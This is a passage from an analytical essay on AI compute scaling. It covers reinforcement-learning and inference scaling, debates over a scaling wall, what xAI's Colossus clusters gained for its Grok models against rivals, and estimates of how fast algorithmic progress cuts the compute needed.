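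Figures from the same work allow a rough estimate of how much the time horizon grows with compute. Time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.5 a year. Effective compute therefore grew about 11.5-fold a year while the time horizon grew 3.3-fold, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about three times longer. By the same calculation, Colossus 2's 45% lead would make the horizon about 20% longer.

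Whether returns to compute are diminishing depends partly on the measure. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. But if the straight line holds, each one also triples the horizon, from one hour to three, then nine, then 27, though each tripling takes ten times as much compute as the last.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

The scaling laws discussed so far concern pre-training. Since late 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning (RL) during post-training. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

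Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that would predict the results. They used mathematical problems with checkable answers, and found that the share of new problems a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^b)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 1, the model makes 91% of the gain with ten times C_mid and 99% with a hundred times. After that, more compute improves the success rate very little unless the developer changes something else.

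The curve made good predictions. In the largest experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely.

The ceiling also depended on the training method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in longer ones, so a laboratory that can run only small experiments may choose the wrong method. Pre-training mattered as well. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

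These experiments are large by academic standards but tiny compared with Colossus's capacity. The roughly 440,000 Blackwell chips that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in about 14 minutes.

Research from 2026 suggests that RL scales predictably in some settings, but less consistently than pre-training. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average game scores were hard to extrapolate, but their Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, rose by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers used these results to plan a run with 100 times the compute of most of their earlier experiments, and it set a new record on Craftax. But in part of the Craftax range, the best model size moved in the wrong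 direction as compute increased, and they argue that researchers should not expect a scaling law for every environment.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of such forecasts for language models varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. They also asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more often. After training on 48,000 mathematical problems, their models usually did better with one attempt at each problem. With 1,024 attempts, they often solved fewer problems than before, which suggests that RL had narrowed the range of strategies they would try. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model almost always failed. RL raised its success rate there from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

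### Is reinforcement learning an inefficient use of compute?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is the best-known critic of spending much more on RL. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two graphs, published by OpenAI when it announced o1, that show the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Giving the model 100 times as much inference compute to reason with raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later graph for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

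One explanation is that RL gives the model very little to learn from. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token, whereas in RL it may write many thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pre-training.

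Scaling up RL still took little extra compute at first because RL started as such a small share of training. If it accounts for 1% of the training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that RL had reached about half of the total. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take a million times more RL compute, which no cluster could supply.

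Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the more efficient use of compute but disputes how large the advantage is. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 graphs, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, so the slope for o1 may be a poor guide to later models.

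I find Epoch AI's objection to the exact figure of 10,000 convincing, but it doesn't refute Ord's broader point. Meta reports smooth gains from RL on Muse Spark, including on problems that were not in its training, and those gains also grow with the logarithm of compute. A better training recipe produces a larger gain from the same proportional increase in compute, but each further gain of the same size still takes several times as much compute as the last.

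### Letting a model think for longer

More inference compute improves results without changing the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its accuracy on hard problems tends to rise by a similar number of points each time this reasoning doubles in length. Ord found that accuracy commonly rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute across models and benchmarks, though some pairs of model and benchmark leveled off sooner.

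A company pays for a training run once and can spread the expense over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord estimates that most of the early improvement from reasoning models came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which made each answer about 30 times more expensive.

That expense falls quickly for any given level of ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost generally falls five- to tenfold per year.

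Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. During RL, Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning. The model at first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Meta also runs several agents in parallel on one problem, which uses more compute without making the user wait much longer.

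This means extra chips are useful to the owner of a large cluster even if no training run needs them. The owner can use them to give existing users better answers or to serve more users at the same quality, but the benefit lasts only while the chips are running.

### Has scaling hit a wall?

People who claim that scaling has hit a wall usually mean pre-training, and their main reason is the shortage of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data "the fossil fuel of AI" in 2024. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

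A shortage of text could limit what a machine like Colossus can do. At the Chinchilla formula's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, three months of training on all of Colossus 2, as it stood in June 2026, would require a model with about 5 trillion parameters and 106 trillion tokens of text. That is about 75 times as much text as Chinchilla used.

If a developer has already used all its text and can only make the model larger, the term B/D^β stops shrinking. With the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase in compute then removes 28% of the reducible loss instead of 34%, the next removes 18% of what remains, and the one after that removes 10%. About half of the original reducible loss remains however large the model becomes. A fixed supply of text would therefore make returns diminish gradually, over several orders of magnitude of compute.

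The supply of training data isn't fixed, however. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* argues that strong demand has created a new industry that pays people to produce data and builds RL environments. Three companies in this industry, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. This kind of data eases the shortage, but it costs much more than text from the web.

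The other main evidence for a wall is that some large models disappointed people. GPT-4.5 is the usual example, but it scored 0.49 points higher than GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, close to the 0.55 points that the best models gain in a typical year. It disappointed people largely because smaller reasoning models had already overtaken it.

Progress continued in 2026. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Muse Spark reached 58% in April 2026 with several agents working in parallel, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The test conditions differed, but not by enough to explain so large a rise.

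These scores show that AI progress as a whole has not stalled. They are much weaker evidence about pre-training, because the newer models also benefited from better algorithms, better data, more RL and longer reasoning. The scores are compatible with Ord's position. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, he explained that compute still brings steady gains, but that these gains depend on exponentially growing inputs and so cannot continue forever.

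A much larger pre-training run would be a better test, but there is no public record of one. Grok 4, which xAI trained on Colossus 1 and released in July 2025, is still the largest training run in the published estimates, and about half of its compute seems to have gone into reinforcement learning rather than pre-training.

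## What did Colossus buy its owner?

Colossus made xAI competitive with the leading AI companies about two years after Musk founded the company, but has not given it a lasting lead. Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI trained at Colossus 1, both scored slightly below OpenAI's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). SpaceXAI has not yet released Grok 5, so it has no scores, and Musk says the company's current models trail Anthropic's.

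Colossus is close to a natural experiment. xAI, a company with almost no track record, acquired one of the world's largest AI machines within months, and outside testers compared its models with those of older rivals. But nobody can observe xAI without Colossus, so other differences between xAI and its rivals could also have affected the result. The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The score for Grok 4.5 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into its own Intelligence Index.

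| Model | Released | Training compute | RL share of chip time | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 10% | ECI 138.7 (o1: 142.3) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 50% | ECI 147.4 (o3-pro: 148.8) |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | no public estimate | not public | Intelligence Index 54 (Claude Fable 5: 60) |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | no public estimate | not public | reportedly level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
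| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | no public estimate | not public | about level with Claude Opus 5.0, according to Musk |

### Grok 3: ten times the compute

Grok 3 is the clearest test of the brute-force argument because xAI's compute jumped so much at once. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok 3 took about ten times as much and was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

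The ECI score rose from 130.4 for Grok 2 to 138.7 for Grok 3. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, Grok 3's time horizon was about 3.2 times as long as Grok 2's. The scaling results for time horizons predict about a threefold increase from ten times the compute, so the extra chips seem to have had about the expected effect. The close match is partly luck, since both scores are uncertain by several points and xAI presumably improved its methods between the two models.

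However, rivals were already ahead. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.3 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, scored 141.6. Both models reason at length before answering, unlike the version of Grok 3 in the index. Among models that answered directly, Grok 3 was slightly ahead of GPT-4.5 (137.2) and further ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro (135.3). Grok 3 mini, a smaller xAI model that did reason, scored 140.7.

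The rivals also used less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Grok 3 used about 15 times as much as GPT-4, which is at least five times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet used.

If xAI had lacked Colossus and trained Grok 3 with only as much compute as Grok 2, a tenth of what it used, Grok 3 would have scored about 8 points lower, at about 131. The best models passed that level in May 2024, nine months before Grok 3 came out. If progress between o1-preview and o1 was steady, the best models passed Grok 3's actual score around the end of October 2024, three and a half months before its release. By this estimate, Colossus, which had cost about $5.3 billion when its first 100,000 chips started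 work, moved xAI five or six months closer to the front. The error in the scores could easily change this estimate by two months either way.

### Grok 4: as much reinforcement learning as pre-training

For Grok 4, xAI kept pre-training compute at about the Grok 3 level and put its extra compute into reinforcement learning (RL). The company said it used ten times as much RL compute as before, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that RL and pre-training received equal shares of compute, which it calls an industry first.

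Based on these statements, if Grok 4 used one unit of compute for pre-training and one for RL, Grok 3 used one unit for pre-training and a tenth of a unit for RL. Grok 4 therefore used about 1.8 times as much compute in total, close to the ratio between Epoch AI's two estimates.

xAI was probably counting chip time, though, and RL uses chips less efficiently. The model spends most of RL writing out its attempts, one token after another, and a chip may complete only a third or a quarter as many operations per hour as it does in pre-training. In that case, RL accounted for half of the chip time but only about a fifth to a quarter of the FLOP, and the total was nearer 4 × 10^26 than 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies on vague statements from xAI. It puts the training run at 246 million H100-hours, which 200,000 H100s could supply in about seven weeks, and the cost at $490 million.

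Grok 4's results are the best evidence that brute force can work for a newcomer. Its ECI score of 147.4 was between those of OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, and its gap with o3-pro was well within the margin of error. Google's best model at the time scored 146.2 and Anthropic's scored 143.1. xAI, which did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-3, had caught up with or passed every competitor in the index.

Grok 4 appeared far ahead on some individual tests. TBPN Digest reports that it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 26.9% for the runner-up, though the 44.4% came from a version that ran several agents in parallel. Grok 4 also got every question right on the 2025 AIME math competition, which TBPN Digest took as a sign that the questions had leaked into its training data. The ECI is the better guide here because it combines many benchmarks, and it gives a much less dramatic result.

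### GPT-5, a month later

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, four weeks after Grok 4. It scored 150.0 on the ECI, 2.6 points above Grok 4, and Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that it used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

According to the newsletter, the fivefold saving probably doesn't reflect genuine software progress. A simpler explanation is that the two companies used different methods at the same time, and OpenAI's were more efficient. Treating the saving as a month of ordinary software progress would imply a ridiculous yearly saving of 5^12, or about 240 million times. The newsletter gives this figure as an example of how such calculations go wrong.

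OpenAI's advantage was in post-training. Until the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In a hypothetical case, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model. Using them on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time than the company could manage. Anthropic was already beating it at coding, and customers were expecting a model called GPT-5.

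This counts heavily against the idea that the largest training run produces the best model. It counts much less against the idea that the company with the most compute does, because the final run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute budget for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on projections. If Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, a run with a fifth of the compute would cost roughly $100 million, or about 1% of OpenAI's 2025 budget. Much of the rest could go into experiments to find better training methods, so OpenAI may well have used more compute than xAI overall, even though its model took less to train.

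The one-fifth figure is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, and estimates for its models vary widely. Epoch AI has listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as low-precision, while other Epoch AI figures put the same model at 4 × 10^26, more than six times as much. But even if GPT-5 had used half as much compute as Grok 4, xAI would have gained nothing from the other half.

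By the end of 2025, eight models ranked above Grok 4 on the ECI, and xAI had no newer model that scored higher. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was 6.6 points ahead of Grok 4.

### The models of 2026

xAI's next major model came a full year after Grok 4. In the meantime it released smaller updates and built most of Colossus 2. Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, 2026 and, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, was the first model that the company trained with Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. It has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model that had been handling most of Grok's work on X, as IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported.

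Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. The number of companies with a model above 50 rose from two in early June to six by mid-July. One of the six was Moonshot, a Chinese company that owns none of the world's largest data centers. Eight days after Grok 4.5 came out, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57.

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reports that it matched OpenAI's July model on an AI index. If the index was Artificial Analysis's, Grok had gained five points in five weeks. Grok 4.7 came out on September 21, with 2.1 trillion parameters, according to *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026).

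We can't calculate how much compute SpaceXAI used from these parameter counts, because large models now commonly use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and the company has not said how much text it trained its models on. It is possible that no Grok model has yet made full use of Colossus 2, in which case there has barely been a test of what the larger cluster can do.

In September 2026, the top three models on the ECI were GPT-6 Astra with 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI gave no score for Grok in that announcement, but if Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI as well, it was roughly four points behind the leader. The top score had risen by 16 points in the 13 months since GPT-5, so four points correspond to about three months of progress. This estimate is generous to Grok, because a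 developer can tune a model to do well on one index without improving it as much elsewhere.

Musk himself was more modest, writing in mid-September that Grok 4.7 was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 5.0 but not Opus 5.1, and that its handling of images and other media still needed work, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

### Musk's forecasts

Late that month, Musk said he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceXAI would have a model at the level of GPT-6 or Claude Fable within two to three months. He added that the company might take first place in about six months if its progress kept accelerating. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) reported both forecasts on September 27, so the first deadline falls between late November and late December 2026 and the second in late March 2027.

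The first forecast is very likely to fail. Two weeks before making it, Musk had ranked the coming models and expected only Grok 4.9 to match GPT-6 Astra or Fable. SpaceXAI has not yet released even Grok 4.8. In mid-September, Musk had said that this 2.5-trillion-parameter model would finish training within the week. On November 10, it had only just moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Musk partly blamed a rewrite of the company's software, in which engineers replaced two widely used tools with their own C and C++ code.

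On the same day, Musk said Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He then announced a limited release for mid-November, followed by one or two weeks of refinement. That period had passed by December 6, when Schock found no official release date, price or benchmark result (*Grok 4.8*, 2026). Some people took a faint "9" in a teaser image to mean a December 9 release. The newest text model in the company's release notes was still Grok 4.7.

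The six-month forecast is still unresolved, but it probably depends on Grok 5, which Musk expects to overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Asked in September how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, he said Grok 5 would be the model to get there. In December 2025 he had suggested that the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026, which would therefore require Grok 5 to arrive within weeks.

His earlier forecasts were also optimistic, though some were not far off. He expected to have the world's best model by December 2024, but Grok 3 came out two months late and a few points behind o1. In June 2026 he said early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Claude Opus or perhaps above it, and it scored two points below Opus 4.8. He also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of 2026. New models came out in July, August and September, but none did in October or November.

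### What else was different about xAI

xAI started late. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT when Musk founded the company, so equal compute in 2025 did not mean equal experience. This makes Colossus look less useful than it was. But a latecomer can also copy. OpenAI had shown that RL on reasoning worked before xAI scaled it up, and anyone could read the published research on pre-training.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023 like xAI, suggest that copying matters a great deal. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI in January 2025, slightly more than Grok 3, and came out a month earlier. A newcomer evidently didn't need a cluster like Colossus to reach that level. DeepSeek may have had help from distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, so its success doesn't prove that a company could lead the field this way. Six months after R1, Grok 4 was clearly ahead of everything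 DeepSeek had released, and extra compute is a plausible reason.

Meta also had plenty of chips, and a much longer history in AI research than xAI, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 in April 2025, six points below Grok 3. Epoch AI notes that Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat the leading models either, though Meta trained it with far more compute than most of them. So xAI's engineers deserve some of the credit for the good models trained on Colossus. Some have since left, including co-founder Igor Babuschkin, a month after Grok 4 launched. The loss of senior researchers could explain part of the slow year that followed, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

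Rivals also had more compute in total, even when xAI owned one of the largest sites. A company can't easily spread one training run over many distant data centers, but it can run thousands of separate experiments across them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher named You says the leading companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Measured by total compute, xAI had less of an advantage than the size of Colossus suggested. The heavy use of compute for experiments supports the brute-force argument in general but weakens the case for one giant cluster.

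Data and software held the company back as well. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 extra training on data from Cursor, presumably because the company lacked good records of how programmers work. Grok 4.8 was late partly because of the software rewrite, and the team also revised the examples of good answers it used in post-training. More chips would not have solved either problem directly, though they might have sped up testing of the fixes.

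Benchmark tuning would have the opposite effect, making Grok look better than it is. The ECI combines many tests, some of which Epoch AI runs itself, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. Any developer can train for popular benchmarks, so tuning distorts the comparison only if xAI did more of it than its rivals. Grok 4 had a huge lead on Humanity's Last Exam but came second on the ECI, which gives some reason to suspect that xAI did.

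Finally, SpaceXAI doesn't use all its compute to make better models. It also needs chips to serve its users, and InternetUA reports that Musk sees little point in making a model endlessly smarter for many practical tasks, so speed and scale compete with training for chips. The same article, citing Barron's, puts the company's AI capacity at about 1.4 GW in the second quarter of 2026. Colossus 1, which trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, accounts for roughly a quarter of that. Anthropic, whose model Musk calls a masterpiece, now rents all of Colossus 1.

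The lease weakens any comparison between the size of Colossus and the quality of Grok, because much of the hardware is no longer available for Grok. It also suggests that Musk doesn't see a shortage of chips as the main reason Grok is behind Claude, since it gives Claude's developer, Anthropic, the use of 276,000 H100-equivalents. The rent may simply be worth more to SpaceXAI than the older chips are, now that it has Colossus 2, but the company still had compute to spare while its models were behind.

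## How fast do better algorithms and data cut the compute needed?

Better algorithms and data probably cut the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both figures are right, better algorithms and data have lately mattered at least as much as larger clusters.

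The rate is hard to measure because methods and compute have improved at the same time, and companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Researchers have tried to separate the effects in two ways.

### Tracking the cheapest model

The simpler way is to choose a benchmark score and follow the smallest amount of training compute with which anybody has reached it. For two successive record-holders, the calculation is:

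yearly reduction = (old compute ÷ new compute)^(12 ÷ months between them)

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B, which came out in September 2024. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to about 40-fold a year (10^(12/7.5)).

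This method needs no theory of how compute produces capability, but it relies on very few models, because only a handful ever hold the record at any one score. Because it always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, it tends to select estimates that are too low. Short gaps between models make the errors worse, as in the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4.

### Fitting a statistical model

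The alternative is to use all the models at once and let a formula divide the credit between compute and methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each token of training text becomes more useful every year:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the time in years, and g and h are the yearly rates at which parameters and tokens of text become more useful. If g is 0.5 and h is 0.6, then after a year each parameter is as useful as e^0.5, or 1.65, parameters were at the start, and each token is as useful as e^0.6, or 1.82, tokens were. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.65 × 1.82, or 3, without any new chips.

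"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is about a threefold reduction per year. The estimate comes from fitting a formula to 231 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months. The paper still concludes that growth in compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement over those years, which supports the brute-force argument for that period.

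The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues used test scores instead of loss, with a simpler formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. Models in the same generation of Meta's Llama share nearly the same methods, so k can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the best models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute each year.

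The answer is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4×, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of 20×. A lower k means compute helps less, so better methods have to account for more of the progress.

The ECI puts these capability scores on a different scale, where one unit of capability is about 24 points. With the same k, ten times the compute should add about 9 ECI points. Grok 3 used ten times the compute of Grok 2 and came close to this, gaining about 8 points.

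### The estimates side by side

Most of the figures below come from a February 2026 survey by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led both of the studies just described.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× |
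| Ho and colleagues, 2025, cheapest model | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Aaron Scher, 2025, median | 16× | not given |
| Aaron Scher, 2025, weighted average | about 60× | not given |
| Aaron Scher, 2025, overall judgment | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026, overall judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The first interval is wider than the one in the original study because it comes from a later calculation with updated data.

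The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, and none of the others fully captures post-training, because developers publish so little about the compute it takes. Anson Ho's guess of 10×, which he offers very tentatively, is meant to include both.

The evidence for a fast rate is that different methods and datasets all show the compute needed falling several-fold a year. In a single comparison from the same survey, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which implies a similar gain of 2× to 5× a year.

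All these estimates would be too high if models had improved more at passing tests than at useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 trial in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The benchmark gains could still be real, but the benchmarks evidently don't measure everything employers need.

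### Did Grok 3 distort the fastest estimate?

Scher's figure of about 60× is the highest in the table, and critics have suggested that xAI is partly responsible for it. Scher divided the Artificial Analysis index into levels five points apart and tracked the model that needed the least compute at each level. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2× to 30,000×. Scher averaged their logarithms, giving more weight to the levels that seemed more reliable, and got 57×. The median was 16×.

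One critic argued that the result was due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think both companies used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of capability, any ordinary successor will look like a breakthrough in efficiency.

Something like this did happen at the level with the 30,000× estimate, where Grok 3 was the first model in the data. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, and methods can't have improved that much in a week. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached that level two months before Grok 3, but Scher left it out because nobody had a good estimate of its compute.

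Scher then repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, and the three levels that involved neither model gave between 16× and 26×. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but said that a drop from 57× to 44× is large when only two models are removed. Their forecasts for the next year were fairly similar, at about 13× for the critic and 20× for Scher.

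The median is the better summary because a single unusual model barely changes it. It may still be somewhat too high, because newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models get part of their score from longer thinking, which uses inference compute that this method leaves out.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than creating a new one. Latecomers know that the goal is achievable, and they can often read how someone else achieved it. They can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Like most such figures, the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

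Progress at the frontier means getting a better result from a given amount of compute than anyone has before. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, helps much less with this than with catching up. If the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a rival might copy most of its abilities with a small fraction of that, but using the full 10^25 FLOP for copying wouldn't produce a model far better than the original.

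Frontier progress is also harder to measure. A direct test would compare this year's best model with one trained with last year's methods and the same very large amount of compute, but companies rarely train the second model. The 6× estimate is probably the closest to a frontier rate, because it uses the best models at each date and excludes distilled ones.

The frontier rate is the one to use in forecasting when AI will reach a new ability, while the catch-up rate matters more for competition between companies. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about a year. At 3× a year, it takes about two years.

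### Do the best developers use more compute or less?

The statistical estimates could also be wrong by a large factor because the 2024 study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens when the quality of a developer's methods is related to how much compute or data it uses.

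If the best-funded companies also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The formula doesn't account for differences in methods between companies, so it overestimates how much the extra compute and data helped. That leaves less improvement to attribute to progress over time, so the estimated rate of progress is too low.

The error goes the other way if good methods let a company manage with less. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, if Anthropic can beat xAI's model with a modest amount of data, it has little reason to use more. Grok 3 looks like a real case of this, since it took at least five times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored lower. Universities fit the opposite pattern, since they tend to have less compute and older methods.

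Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year in how efficiently models use data. The formula gave an estimate of only 16.5% when better methods coincided with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they coincided with less data (a correlation of −0.5).

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study's estimate of progress is too high. The study's fit put the exponent β in the Chinchilla formula at about 0.04, but controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, put it at about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to a factor of 3^(1/9), or about 13% a year.

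This argument is too rough to adopt as a correction. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data. But Anson Ho, whose estimate it challenges, called it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The 2025 method is less vulnerable to it because it measures the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods, but it is limited by having only 12 such models.

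### What the gains consist of

A rate of 10× a year is hard to believe if it comes only from better algorithms. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3, so a steady 10× a year would make V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

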